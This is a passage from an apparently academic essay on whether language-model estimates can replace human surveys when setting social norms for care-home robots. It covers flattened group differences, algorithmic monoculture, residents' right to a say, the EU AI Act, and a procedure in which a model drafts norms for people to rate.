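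Eriksson and colleagues corrected for sampling error, which raised the compression values slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54. That correction compares random halves of each sample, so it wouldn't remove an error that affects both halves equally. Some of the measured compression may come from errors in the survey. Careless answers probably don't explain most of it, because the correlations for kissing and flirting show that the survey contains real differences.

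### Residents and staff

Suppose a care home asks people to rate how acceptable it is for a robot to enter a resident's room without knocking, from 0 to 9. The residents rate it 2 on average, because it is their bedroom. The staff rate it 8, because waiting at every door would slow down the laundry round. If equal numbers answer, the overall average is 5, which describes neither group. A robot that refuses anything rated below 4 would enter without knocking. If twice as many residents as staff answered, the average would fall to 4, so the result also depends on who responds.

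A model that estimated 5.0 would have zero error in a validation study. The designer could ask the model about each group separately, but the estimates might still be too close together. If the model gave 4 for residents and 6 for staff, it would correctly rate staff higher but show only a third of the actual difference, a compression of 0.33. The robot would still go in, even if the decision were based on the residents' estimated rating alone.

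A survey that reports only averages also hides this disagreement, and most comparisons between models and people so far have used averages. But a survey also records individual answers. If it asked people whether they were residents or staff, an analyst can separate the groups later, which isn't possible with a single model estimate.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether models can stand in for members of particular groups in the United States. They recruited 3,200 participants covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability, and asked them open-ended questions, such as what it is like to be a member of their group in American society today. They then told four models to answer as members of the same groups, collected 100 answers for each group and question,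 and compared these with the participants' answers.

The researchers give two reasons to expect models to misrepresent groups. First, online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability, so when the words "a blind person" appear, a sighted person may well have written them. A model told to answer as a blind person may produce what others imagine blind people think. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which favors a group's typical answer over its less common ones.

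The results supported both predictions, the second more consistently. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. The models imitated outsiders more for some groups than for others. On the question about life in America, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see "the images of crowds at the border". These results give designers good reason to ask blind patients themselves how they feel about a quiet robot in a corridor.

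Two details limit how far these results apply to norms. When the models judged whether a message was offensive, a task closer to rating appropriateness, their answers did not resemble outsiders' more than insiders', though they still varied less than people's. On one measure of variety, people placed their own answers on a five-point scale while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers, which may explain some of the difference. The models date from 2023, but Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as models learn from ordinary online text in the same way.

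### Whose norms the ratings resemble

A uniform answer may still suit one group better than another. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, compared 11 models with 100 Americans on 400 short rules about social and moral behavior, taken from sources such as Reddit and the *Dear Abby* advice column. People and models estimated what share of others would agree with each rule, choosing from five options ranging from "under 1%" to "over 90%". The researchers then measured how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

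Nine of the 11 models gave answers closest to those of people aged 18 to 29, and the other two gave answers closest to those of people in their thirties. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children, and hardly any care-home residents fit that description.

The income results only partly support the paper's conclusion that models align with wealthier people. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but GPT-4o and two Gemini models were closest to those earning under $30,000. A list of closest groups also doesn't show how much closer each group was than the others, and dividing 100 people by age and income must make some groups small. The human answers date from 2019 and 2020, more than four years before the models'.

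The models agreed with each other more than people did, but not by much. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored 0.11 to 0.16, depending on the prompt, and people scored −0.03. People's estimates of what others think therefore agreed no better than chance on these rules, so the most common answer in a small group is an unreliable standard for any model.

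### Differences between individuals

Even the residents' average of 2 could conceal disagreement. Perhaps eight residents in ten rate entering without knocking at 1, and the other two rate it at 6 because they can't hear a knock and don't want to keep the robot waiting. It is useful to know about this disagreement because the robot could treat each room differently. For other behaviors, such as which side of a corridor to keep to, the robot needs one rule for everyone, so an average may be enough.

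People disagree about more than designers might expect. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, by Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, used ratings of 4,407 statements from about 23 people per statement. Only 12 of 21 participants agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". The researchers scored each statement highly when people both agreed about it and correctly predicted what others thought. Scores calculated separately from two random halves of the participants correlated at only 0.60.

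The researchers then treated each model as a simulated population, so a 90% probability of "yes" counted as 90% of people agreeing. The best of the 35 models had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, and GPT-4o had a correlation of only 0.13. Many models put nearly all the probability on one answer, which made their simulated populations almost unanimous. The researchers think this is probably because developers train models to prefer the answers that people reward. The method may also understate how well models can predict human opinion, since it used the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no" rather than asking each model to estimate the share of people who would agree.

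Statements about success and showing up aren't norms, but moral judgments show a similar pattern. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared human and model judgments of real-life dilemmas. The models matched people when most people agreed, but failed to reproduce the range of opinion when people were divided. If the same holds for robot norms, a model would estimate well whether people think a robot may block a fire exit, but would give little sign that they disagree about whether it should knock.

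Demographic groups may not explain much of this kind of disagreement. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, a summary of earlier work by Whiting and Watts on the same statements, reports surprisingly little variation between groups such as races or political camps. Most sets of shared beliefs covered either few people or few statements. A simulation could therefore reproduce the average view of every demographic group and still miss most of the disagreement. For some norms, job or situation may matter more than demographics. The residents' and staff's ratings, for example, differ because the residents live in the rooms where the staff work.

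### Ways to get more varied answers

Supporters of simulated respondents can reply that designers should ask for more variety, usually through persona prompts. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names common in the group, such as Darnell Pierre. With some exceptions, this brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what those groups said themselves, although a gap remained. The change helped less for White men and women. The method also has no obvious equivalent for blind patients or night nurses, because a name doesn't reveal a disability or a job.

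Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. At 1.4, GPT-4 used a wider range of words than people did, but only because it had started producing nonsense. On the other three measures, its answers were still less varied than people's. In most of the models, short invented biographies, with details such as a pet's name and a favorite meal, produced a wider range of answers than demographic labels did, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare that range with people's. A designer could reasonably use such biographies to think of situations to ask about, but not to estimate how many residents hold each view.

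*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports that prompting a model to consider a wider range of values substantially reduced the gap between model and human judgments. This is the most encouraging result for prompting, but it concerns moral advice, and nobody has shown that the prompt works for questions about robots in a care home.

A designer can also ask a model for a distribution directly: "Out of 100 residents, how many would choose each rating?" In the closest test, Galarnyk and colleagues asked models what share of people would agree with a rule, then compared the answers with people's guesses about that share, not with the actual share. With the options laid out in a table, the models' answers were on average between 0.4 and 1.5 steps from people's most common answer on a five-option scale. Using a table cut GPT-3.5's error from between 1.7 and 1.9 steps to between 0.5 and 0.7.

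When a model predicts a distribution of answers, staff can at least check the predicted level of disagreement against residents' actual answers. If it predicts that 90% of residents would object to the robot entering without knocking, but only 10 of the first 20 asked object, the designer knows not to rely on that prediction.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is the most promising reply in principle. If the examples included residents' and staff's own ratings, labelled by group, the model could learn the difference between 2 and 8 directly. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave open whether training on text linked to its authors' identities would avoid the problems they found. But none of the studies here fine-tuned a model on local norm ratings, so it is unknown how much of the difference between groups fine-tuning would recover.

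The nearest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who fitted a statistical combination of all 35 models to the human scores. It accounted for 36% of the variation in scores for statements it hadn't been fitted to, compared with at most 17% for a single model. Human data clearly helped, but a designer who has collected enough local ratings to train a model has already done much of the survey. Fine-tuning would be worthwhile mainly if ratings from one care home improved the estimates for the next.

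### Many robots with one model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines algorithmic monoculture as the use of a single algorithm for all decisions in a domain. Most research on it concerns hiring and lending. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off because they all make the same mistakes, even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each of them had.

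Suppose 100 care homes each need to decide whether robots should knock, and each source of advice has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the homes use independent sources, about ten will get it wrong. If they all use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will get it wrong and a 90% chance that none will. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases.

Whether a shared model is worse for an individual depends on what that person wants to avoid. Someone who stays in three of the homes has a 0.1% chance of meeting the mistake in all three if the homes decide independently, and a 10% chance if they share a model. But the chance of meeting it at least once is about 27% with independent decisions and 10% with a shared model. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, where the same people lose out everywhere, and the example shows why the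 objection should be specific about which risk is meant. A shared mistake is also easier to fix, since the manufacturer can correct every robot with one update, but someone must first recognize the mistake, which may be harder when no nearby home does things differently.

Buying robots from different manufacturers may not restore much variety. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues showing that systems can produce the same outcomes even if they share only some components, and two brands of robot could easily run on the same language model. Even different models tend to make similar errors, as the American norm ratings showed. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) also found that the moral reasons chosen by leading models were more alike than those chosen by human annotators. The models agreed with the human majority's verdict in about 88% of cases, but their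 reasons matched people's much less often.

Chance can also determine which mistake spreads. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses research showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar average errors on American norms but disagreed sharply about reading in class. If every school robot used the same one of these models, the choice of supplier would determine whether they all tolerated pupils reading in class.

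How uniform the robots become depends partly on how much buyers leave to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers who used AI assistants converged on common defaults in the choices they handed over, while their other choices stayed diverse. Care homes would probably follow the same pattern, with robots using the model's rule for when to knock only if the home hasn't given the manufacturer its own.

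Shared defaults needn't be permanent, either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* studied a freight market in which language models chose the carriers, and prices and ratings responded to their choices. The models' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether the concentration lasted depended on the market's rules. For robots, the equivalent rule would be whether staff can change a default themselves or have to wait for the manufacturer to do it. If nobody changes the default, people may get used to robots that don't knock, and a later survey would record the model's original mistake as the local norm.

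## The objection that affected people lose their say

Another objection is that people who have to live with a robot are entitled to a part in deciding how it behaves, and that a correct guess about their views doesn't give them one. This would still apply to better models, which might one day estimate every local rule, and every difference between residents and staff, correctly. Suppose the manager of a care home uses a model to predict how each resident would rate a robot that enters bedrooms without knocking, and sets the robot's rule based on the predictions, which are all exactly right. Nobody has asked the residents, so none of them could refuse. If one of them dislikes the rule, the manager may blame the supplier, who may blame the model.

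### The case against artificial participants

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) make this argument about research in general. They reviewed 16 proposals for using generative AI in place of human participants. Thirteen were papers or technical reports, and three were commercial products that simulate users or customers. The proposals covered fields such as psychology, economics, marketing and software engineering, but not robotics. By their count, ten favored substitution, five mixed support with concern, and one was critical.

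Fourteen of the proposals argued that models would speed up research or allow more of it, eight that they would make it cheaper, and eight that they could add demographic diversity. Six claimed that models could protect people from harm, for example by letting researchers test what to say to someone who is suicidal without involving anyone at risk. The argument about protection also applies to robots to some extent, since researchers should not startle a frail resident to learn how she reacts when a robot comes up behind her.

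Agnew and colleagues describe four practical problems with these proposals. Models make things up. They retain the attitudes of the period their training text comes from, so a model trained on text from before 2018 would not reflect the change in social media users' privacy concerns that spring. They represent minority views poorly. They also produce only language, while researchers sometimes need to measure reaction times or facial expressions. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical progress may solve all four problems. Their main argument is that substitution also conflicts with three values they call representation, inclusion and understanding, and that no improvement in the models can remove this conflict.

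Agnew and colleagues use "representation" to mean that someone actively brings people's needs and interests into the process and responds when these change. By "inclusion" they mean that participants have power over the process. Participants help set its agenda, can influence it as it goes along, and have some recourse if it harms them. Understanding requires that a researcher can imagine trading places with a participant. They illustrate this with an alien that appears in a laboratory one night, nudges the mouse and records a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher can't add the alien to the results, because there is no evidence that a preference caused the 2. Language models are less foreign than the alien, since they learn from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues doubt that a researcher can imagine trading places with one.

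Only the objection about inclusion clearly still applies if the model is assumed to be perfectly accurate. If a model's estimates always matched the residents' current views and the manager always acted on those estimates, the residents' interests would shape the decision much as representation requires. Agnew and colleagues point out that the 16 proposals include no method for correcting a model that goes wrong. This is a fair criticism of those proposals, but it doesn't show that correction is impossible. The argument about understanding mostly concerns whether researchers can trust what they infer from a model, and by assumption the manager can trust these estimates.

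Even if a language model's answers are accurate, using them in place of human participants takes away people's power to withhold their data, drop out, complain or resist. A participant who sees something unethical can also go to a regulator or a newspaper, which Agnew and colleagues say a language model won't do.

### What a perfect prediction could supply

Having a say involves at least four things: consent, the standing to contest a rule, a traceable reason for the rule, and the chance to change one's mind through discussion. An accurate prediction of people's views could provide some of these better than others.

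A language model can't give consent on a resident's behalf. If it predicts that a care home resident would let the robot into her bedroom, the manager has good evidence of what she wants but doesn't have her permission. The robot should stay out if she actually refuses, whereas the manager can still decide to send it in if a model only predicts that she would. Doctors sometimes have to act on what an unconscious patient would probably want, and a care home may have to do the same for residents with advanced dementia, but most residents can answer for themselves. Not every rule needs everyone's consent. In a shared corridor, one person's refusal would stop the robot for everybody, so residents can reasonably expect a fair procedure there but not a veto.

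A person has standing to contest a rule if they can object to it and somebody has to respond. Even if a perfect model predicted every complaint and a conscientious manager used the predictions to prevent most of them, a resident with a complaint would still need someone to take it to. But a complaints procedure works equally well whether the original rule came from a model or a survey. A home could start with a model's estimates and put a label on the robot naming the member of staff who can change its rules. So this part of the objection is a much stronger reason to add a complaints procedure than to avoid replacing surveys with a model.

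A resident who complains will probably want to know why the rule exists. Atuhurra recommends using prompts or further training to give robots' language models four ways of repairing trust after a mistake: apology, denial, explanation and promise. If a robot spilled a resident's tea and then denied it, she could fairly ask why it was designed to do that. A supplier with good records could tell her which model and prompt produced the estimate that residents would find denial acceptable, and when. If the estimate was accurate, this is a real reason for the rule. But she can't check it without asking the other residents, and the supplier may be unable to run the query again, because developers retire models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. The supplier could ask the model to explain its estimate, but the explanation might have little to do with how the model produced it.

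The chance to change one's mind is the hardest to replace. A resident who wants the robot to knock loudly may change her mind when she learns that the man next door sleeps during the day. A model that perfectly predicted people's first answers would miss that change. To predict their answers after a discussion, researchers would need to specify which discussion, because the result can depend on who turns up, who speaks first and whether anyone thinks of a compromise.

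Discussion also corrects what people believe about each other. Residents could misjudge how their neighbors feel about the robot, as the landlords in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example misjudged each other. An accurate estimate wouldn't correct them if it stayed in the manager's files. A meeting could, and so could publishing the estimate, if the residents believed it.

### What residents changed about a robot

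In participatory design, the people who will use a product or live with it help design it. Robot designers often do this with videos, drawings or storyboards, which can leave out important facts about living with the machine. Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023), in *Situated Participatory Design*, give the example of a robot meant to reduce falls. Its developers, Eftring and Frennert, worked with older people on the design but didn't bring the real robot into homes until a later field test. The robot turned out to be too big for some spaces, and people disliked the ramps it needed to cross thresholds.

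Stegner and colleagues therefore brought a robot when they worked with nine residents of a senior living facility in the American Midwest in the summer of 2022. The residents were 77 to 94 years old. The robot, called Stretch, was 141 cm tall and had an arm that could lift about 1.5 kg.

Each resident began with an hour-long session in their own home. They described a typical day and the help they received, watched a demonstration, worked out with the researchers how the robot should do one task, and then tried it. On two later days, the robot came back and did the task with no researcher in the room. Two researchers operated it from out of sight, one driving it and the other typing what it said. After each visit, the resident could ask for changes.

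One resident at first wanted the robot to deliver the mail without speaking or doing anything else. After the first visit, the resident asked for spoken updates, explaining that the robot was slow and that the apartment's layout made it impossible to see what it was doing. After the second visit, the resident also wanted it to hold a conversation.

Another resident chose newspaper delivery, but the newspaper came late that day, so the robot was late too. The resident dropped the task and asked instead for a cup of ice at 4 pm sharp, for a cocktail. The researchers hadn't discussed ice with this resident, so a survey about newspaper delivery would not have included it.

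Residents also wanted different rules for the door:

| Resident | How the robot should enter |
|---|---|
| R1 | Knock and wait for a response (it would also need a key) |
| R3 | Knock or announce itself, then enter without waiting |
| R6 | Knock and wait |
| R8 | Go straight in if the door is open, otherwise knock and enter |

A single rule based on the average would have suited some of these people badly. The mail delivery also shows that "perfect accuracy" depends on which answer the model is meant to predict. A model that perfectly predicted the resident's first answer would have recommended a silent robot, which the resident no longer wanted after one visit.

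The study also shows why the power to refuse matters. One resident was curious about the idea of an assistive robot and smiled when the robot came in, but became so distressed as it moved around the room that they withdrew from the study. A prediction based on the resident's early enthusiasm would have been wrong. Even a correct prediction would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, whereas the resident could end the session by withdrawing.

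The residents' influence had limits. They volunteered and could all give informed consent, so the study left out people with severe cognitive impairment, who make up a large part of the assisted-living population. The researchers chose each resident's first task from those the resident had mentioned, partly based on what the robot could do. They interviewed three caregivers separately, partly to avoid tension with the residents. The caregivers wanted some oversight of the robot, for instance in case a resident on medication asked it for food that could interact with the drug. One caregiver described the ethical question of how to balance people's dignity and choices against their safety. Residents and caregivers never discussed it together, so even this project didn't provide the kind of discussion that might have changed minds on both sides.

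At the published rates, the nine residents and three caregivers could have received at most $420 in total. The researchers' time cost far more, since two of them had to operate the robot on every visit and they also had to fit it with extra cameras and a louder speaker. Stegner and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to scale and that its findings may not apply to other facilities. A manufacturer couldn't repeat the process in every home it sells to, but it could let each home adjust the rules.

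### Whether surveys give people a say

Defenders of substitution can reply that the surveys it would replace don't give people much of a say either. Nobody promised the Americans in the norm survey, or the online workers in Malle and colleagues' experiments, any influence over a robot, and designers can ignore their answers. If a care-home robot would otherwise have followed the average rating of strangers on Prolific, the residents lose no say when a model estimates that average instead.

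Agnew and colleagues provide some of the best support for this reply. They criticize projects labeled "participatory" in which people are present but have no power. They draw on Sherry Arnstein, a writer on public planning who argued in 1969 that genuine participation redistributes power to people who lack it. An anonymous rating survey doesn't redistribute power, so many human surveys also fail by this standard.

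The table compares four ways of setting the robot's rules in a care home. It assumes that the model is accurate and that the home has no separate complaints procedure.

| What residents might want | Model estimate | Online survey of strangers | Survey of the residents | Sessions like those of Stegner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the robot entering their room | No | No | Only if the survey asks for it and the home honors the answer | Yes, during the study |
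| Someone who must respond to objections | No | No | No | Yes, during the study |
| A reason they can check | Partly | Partly | Yes, as a count of answers | Yes, in their own words |
| Discussion | No | No | Not as part of the survey | With researchers, but not with caregivers |

The reply works well against anyone who defends anonymous surveys of strangers on democratic grounds, but it is much weaker where the alternative is to ask the residents themselves. Residents who receive even a short questionnaire learn that a robot is coming and that someone is still deciding how it should behave. They can leave the questionnaire blank, write an angry comment in the margin, compare answers over lunch, or ask the manager a month later what happened to the results. If the manager ignores their answers, the residents know what they said and can object. If a designer queries a model instead, the residents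 may never find out that there was a decision to challenge.

The reply also leaves the residents' original complaint unanswered. If surveys give people too little influence, that is a reason to give them more, not less. A home could do this fairly cheaply. It could announce the robot before it arrives, let each resident choose the rule for their own door, name someone who can change the shared rules, record where each rule came from, and hold a meeting after the first month. It could also let residents vote on rules that a model has drafted. Most of these steps would still work if the initial settings came from model estimates. A home that started with a model and took these steps would do more for its residents than one that ran an excellent survey and then did not use the results.

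Agnew and colleagues allow for something similar. They suggest that participants could help decide what a project is for, then monitor whether the simulated participants represent them properly. They also accept that some people may prefer to give up their role, but say that designers should ask them first.

Demands for consultation can go too far. Care homes don't usually consult residents about the chime in the lift or the speed of the automatic doors, and few people mind. How much say residents should have seems to depend on how much the robot intrudes and how easily they can avoid it. A robot that carries laundry through the basement needs little more than a phone number for complaints, but one that enters bedrooms needs the residents' permission, especially since the home bought it and residents can't easily move out if they dislike it.

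### What standards and law require

IEEE 7000-2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for handling ethical concerns during system design, includes a process in which engineers consult stakeholders about which values matter to them and rank those values. Robot manners could easily come up in that process. But the standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer can ignore it unless a customer or regulator requires it.

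The European Union's AI Act deals with stakeholder participation mainly in Article 95, on codes of conduct. These codes can promote stakeholders' participation in designing AI systems, but they are voluntary.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act is binding, and requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, this duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private organizations that provide public services. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and how it could harm those groups. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify a national authority of the results.

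Article 27 does not oblige these organizations to talk to the people affected. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties of its own, says that they could involve representatives of those groups. In similar cases, an organization can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. If the article applied to a care robot, a care home could therefore comply by using the manufacturer's assessment, without speaking to any residents.

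Most delivery and care robots will probably fall outside Article 27, because it covers only the kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. A school robot that graded pupils' work could be covered, but one that carried books and greeted pupils in the corridor probably wouldn't be.

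The Act also covers AI in machines and other regulated products. In July 2026, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it so that only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must instead add requirements for such AI to the separate machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements should reflect, and Article 27 isn't among them.

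The amendment also clarifies that software doesn't serve a safety function if its only purpose is something like user assistance, convenience or efficient service. Software that controls whether a robot knocks on a door therefore probably won't count as high-risk, although software that stops the robot from hitting a patient may.

The high-risk duties that do apply will also start later than planned. Those for systems listed in Annex III, including Article 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. For older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030.

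As of October 2026, the AI Act does not require a manufacturer, hospital or care home to consult anyone about when a robot should knock, speak or give way, and its postponed duties will not require it either.

Some other laws come closer to giving affected people a say. Under EU data protection law, an organization planning a high-risk use of personal data must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned. It could therefore have to consult them about a robot's bedroom camera, but not about how polite the robot should be. Employment law in many European countries gives staff representatives the right to be consulted on major changes at work, which may help nurses but not patients. Some countries also require care homes to have residents' councils and to consult them on certain matters. Even if those matters don't include robots, a home could ask its council when the robot should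 knock.

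## Having a model draft norms for people to rate

A residents' council that discusses when a robot should knock could usefully discuss dozens of other questions, such as whether it may switch on a light or interrupt a phone call. A language model can draft a list of candidate norms in seconds for residents and staff to rate. In this hybrid design, the model only suggests norms, and people decide which to accept.

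### The procedure

Suppose 20 residents and 20 staff of a care home take part. The procedure has seven steps, and some save more than others compared with a full elicitation like that of Malle and colleagues, where people supply all the norms.

1. The designer describes the setting: what the robot does, who lives and works there, which rooms it enters and when. This saves nothing, since a full elicitation starts the same way.
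2. The model drafts candidate norms for each room and role, including unusual situations. In a full elicitation, each of the 40 people might spend one minute listing what the robot should do and another listing what it shouldn't, so this step saves 80 minutes.
3. Someone merges duplicates. In a full elicitation with five norms on each list, 40 people would produce 400 typed answers, many of them the same norm in different words. A model's draft is shorter and more consistent, so this step probably saves the researchers the most work.
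4. Residents and staff add what is missing. This uses up some of the time saved, because in a full elicitation the norms already come from them.
5. Everyone rates every norm, for example from 0 to 9. This saves nothing, and a long draft makes it slower. At ten seconds per rating, 80 norms take each person about 13 minutes, or nearly nine hours for all 40.
6. The designer keeps or drops each norm by a rule written down beforehand. For example, the home might keep a norm if the residents' average and the staff's average are both at least 6, drop it if both are below 4, and take the rest to a meeting. A full elicitation needs such a rule too.
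7. The home records where each norm came from, how each group rated it and who made the final decision. This takes a little extra time, but it gives a resident who complains later a reason she can check.

People recognize many norms they don't think to list. This is a better argument for the design than saving time, since the model in this example saves at most 80 minutes out of roughly ten hours of participants' time. It matters most when few people take part, because a small group is more likely to leave a norm out altogether.

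Software could also do the merging, but it might remove differences that matter. In *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) had two language models write items for personality questionnaires and selected 32,000 of them. Programs then screened the items and assembled 40-item forms for experts to review, judging similarity with text embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. When Brooks changed the embedding method, the forms typically had only six of their 40 items in common, even though every form he could evaluate covered all the intended topics. No people rated the items, so the study doesn't show which forms were best. Such software could easily treat "knock and wait" and "knock, then enter" as duplicate norms for a robot, although the residents in Stegner and colleagues' study disagreed about which the robot should do. A person can merge 60 norms fairly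 quickly.

### Norms on neither list

The procedure's main weakness is that people can rate only the norms they are shown. Step 4 is meant to fix this, but people may not add much once they have a list. The workers who described circumstances for Ziems and colleagues' NORMBANK could write their own conditions, and they earned a bonus for each additional condition. Even so, 69% of the conditions they used were ready-made menu options. That may be because the menus were good, and the workers' feedback did lead the researchers to add a category for formal restrictions. But these workers were trained and earned a median of $30 an hour, so unpaid residents filling in a form would probably add less.

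A designer can estimate how much is missing by comparing two lists. Suppose the model drafts 60 norms, and residents and staff list 50 without seeing the draft. Thirty norms appear on both lists. If the human list is a fair sample of all the norms in the home, the model has found 30 out of 50, or 60%, of them. Its 60 norms are then 60% of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_M \times n_H}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

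Here $n_M$ and $n_H$ are the lengths of the model's and the people's lists, and $m$ is the number of norms on both. Together the lists contain 80 different norms, 20 of which came only from people. About 20 more norms are on neither list. This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

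The estimated total depends on what counts as the same norm. It would be 120 under a stricter standard that left 25 matches, and 86 under a looser one that gave 35. False norms also inflate the estimate. If residents and staff rejected 12 of the model's norms, none of which they had listed themselves, the estimate would fall to 48 × 50 / 30 = 80. The designer should calculate the estimate after the ratings, using only the norms that people accepted.

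A more serious problem is that both lists probably favor obvious norms. Suppose the home actually has 200 norms, 50 of them obvious and 150 not:

| Kind of norm | True number | On the model's list | On the people's list | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 50 |
| Less obvious | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 150 |
| All together | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

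The bottom row contains the same counts as before, 60, 50 and 30, and gives the same estimate of 100. But this time 120 norms are missing from both lists, not 20. The overlap consists mostly of obvious norms, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. If $p$ is a norm's chance of being on the model's list and $q$ its chance of being on the people's list, then approximately

$$\hat{N} = \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{cov}(p,q)/(\bar{p}\,\bar{q})}$$

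where $N$ is the true total, $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the average chances, and the covariance is positive when the norms that the model tends to list are also the ones that people tend to list. In the example, the denominator is 2, so the estimate is half the true total.

Estimating the two kinds separately gives the right answers in the table, but only because the numbers are exact. If the less obvious norms had three matches instead of two, their estimate would fall from 150 to 100, and with one match it would rise to 300. The estimate can also be too high, such as when staff leave out fire exits because they assume the manufacturer knows about them. But in most homes, a designer who calculates that 20 norms are missing should probably assume the real number is higher.

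### Anchoring and agreement

Even when a norm is on the list, seeing a draft can change how people respond to it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested for anchoring with 410 online workers, who labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used excerpts from New York discussions about Covid-19 and vaccination, and five people labeled each one. Some workers labeled the excerpts unaided, and others first saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

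The labels chosen by a majority of workers overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when workers saw no suggestions and by 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Workers who saw suggestions weren't faster than those who didn't, but they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

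The experiment also shows that a model can seem more accurate than it is when its answers are compared with those of people who saw its suggestions. On a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. If residents accepted 90% of a model's norms, a manufacturer could wrongly conclude that it needn't survey residents of the next home.

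Expertise doesn't seem to prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. According to Schroeder and colleagues, analysts in the same work who had seen a model's list of topics produced different lists from analysts who hadn't. That task is closer to drafting norms, so the result suggests that a draft may influence which norms people think to add in step 4.

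In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), however, annotators accepted about 70% of suggestions in both rounds, and the researchers concluded that they remained critical. The groups with suggestions were also more accurate. But the stable acceptance rate shows only that annotators didn't become more trusting over time, and they could have been anchored from the start.

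All these experiments tested suggested answers. A draft norm without a rating is closer to a suggested question, so it may affect people's ratings less. Designers should still not show raters the model's own estimates, since those are suggested answers.

Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement whatever its content, threatens drafted norms more directly. In Malle and colleagues' recognition experiment, people accepted about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes and at least 70% of the borrowed prohibitions. Some of these answers were probably right, since many things forbidden in a library are also forbidden in a restaurant. Still, a bare majority of yes answers is weak evidence that a norm exists.

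### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to collect human lists before anyone sees the draft. This keeps the draft from anchoring people's first thoughts and provides the independent list that the two-list estimate needs. It also takes the 80 minutes that the model was supposed to save, or 40 if only half the participants make lists. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) similarly advises researchers who use AI in surveys to make the first designs themselves, because of anchoring and because people may approve a model's work without really checking it.

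Next, the designer mixes the human norms with the model's and adds some deliberately wrong ones, such as "The robot should read residents' letters aloud in the lounge." Suppose the participants answer yes or no, and a share $f$ of them accept the wrong norms. If the same share of people would say yes to any norm they don't really hold, a norm that a share $y$ accepts has true support of about

$$t = \frac{y-f}{1-f}$$

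If 75% of participants accept "The robot should announce itself before entering" but 50% accept the wrong norms, true support is about 50%. The correction is rough because people agree more readily with some statements than others. Some of the wrong norms should be plausible, because very silly ones catch only people who aren't reading. The home should tell participants that the list contains deliberate mistakes, and it must keep those mistakes out of the robot's norms.

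Finally, the designer hides whether a person or a model wrote each norm. This allows a fair comparison between the two, as long as the norms are written in a similar style. It may not reduce anchoring much, since Schroeder and colleagues found little difference when they disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. The home can still tell everyone that a model wrote some of the norms, which people who have to live with the robot are entitled to know.

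### Models that draft political statements

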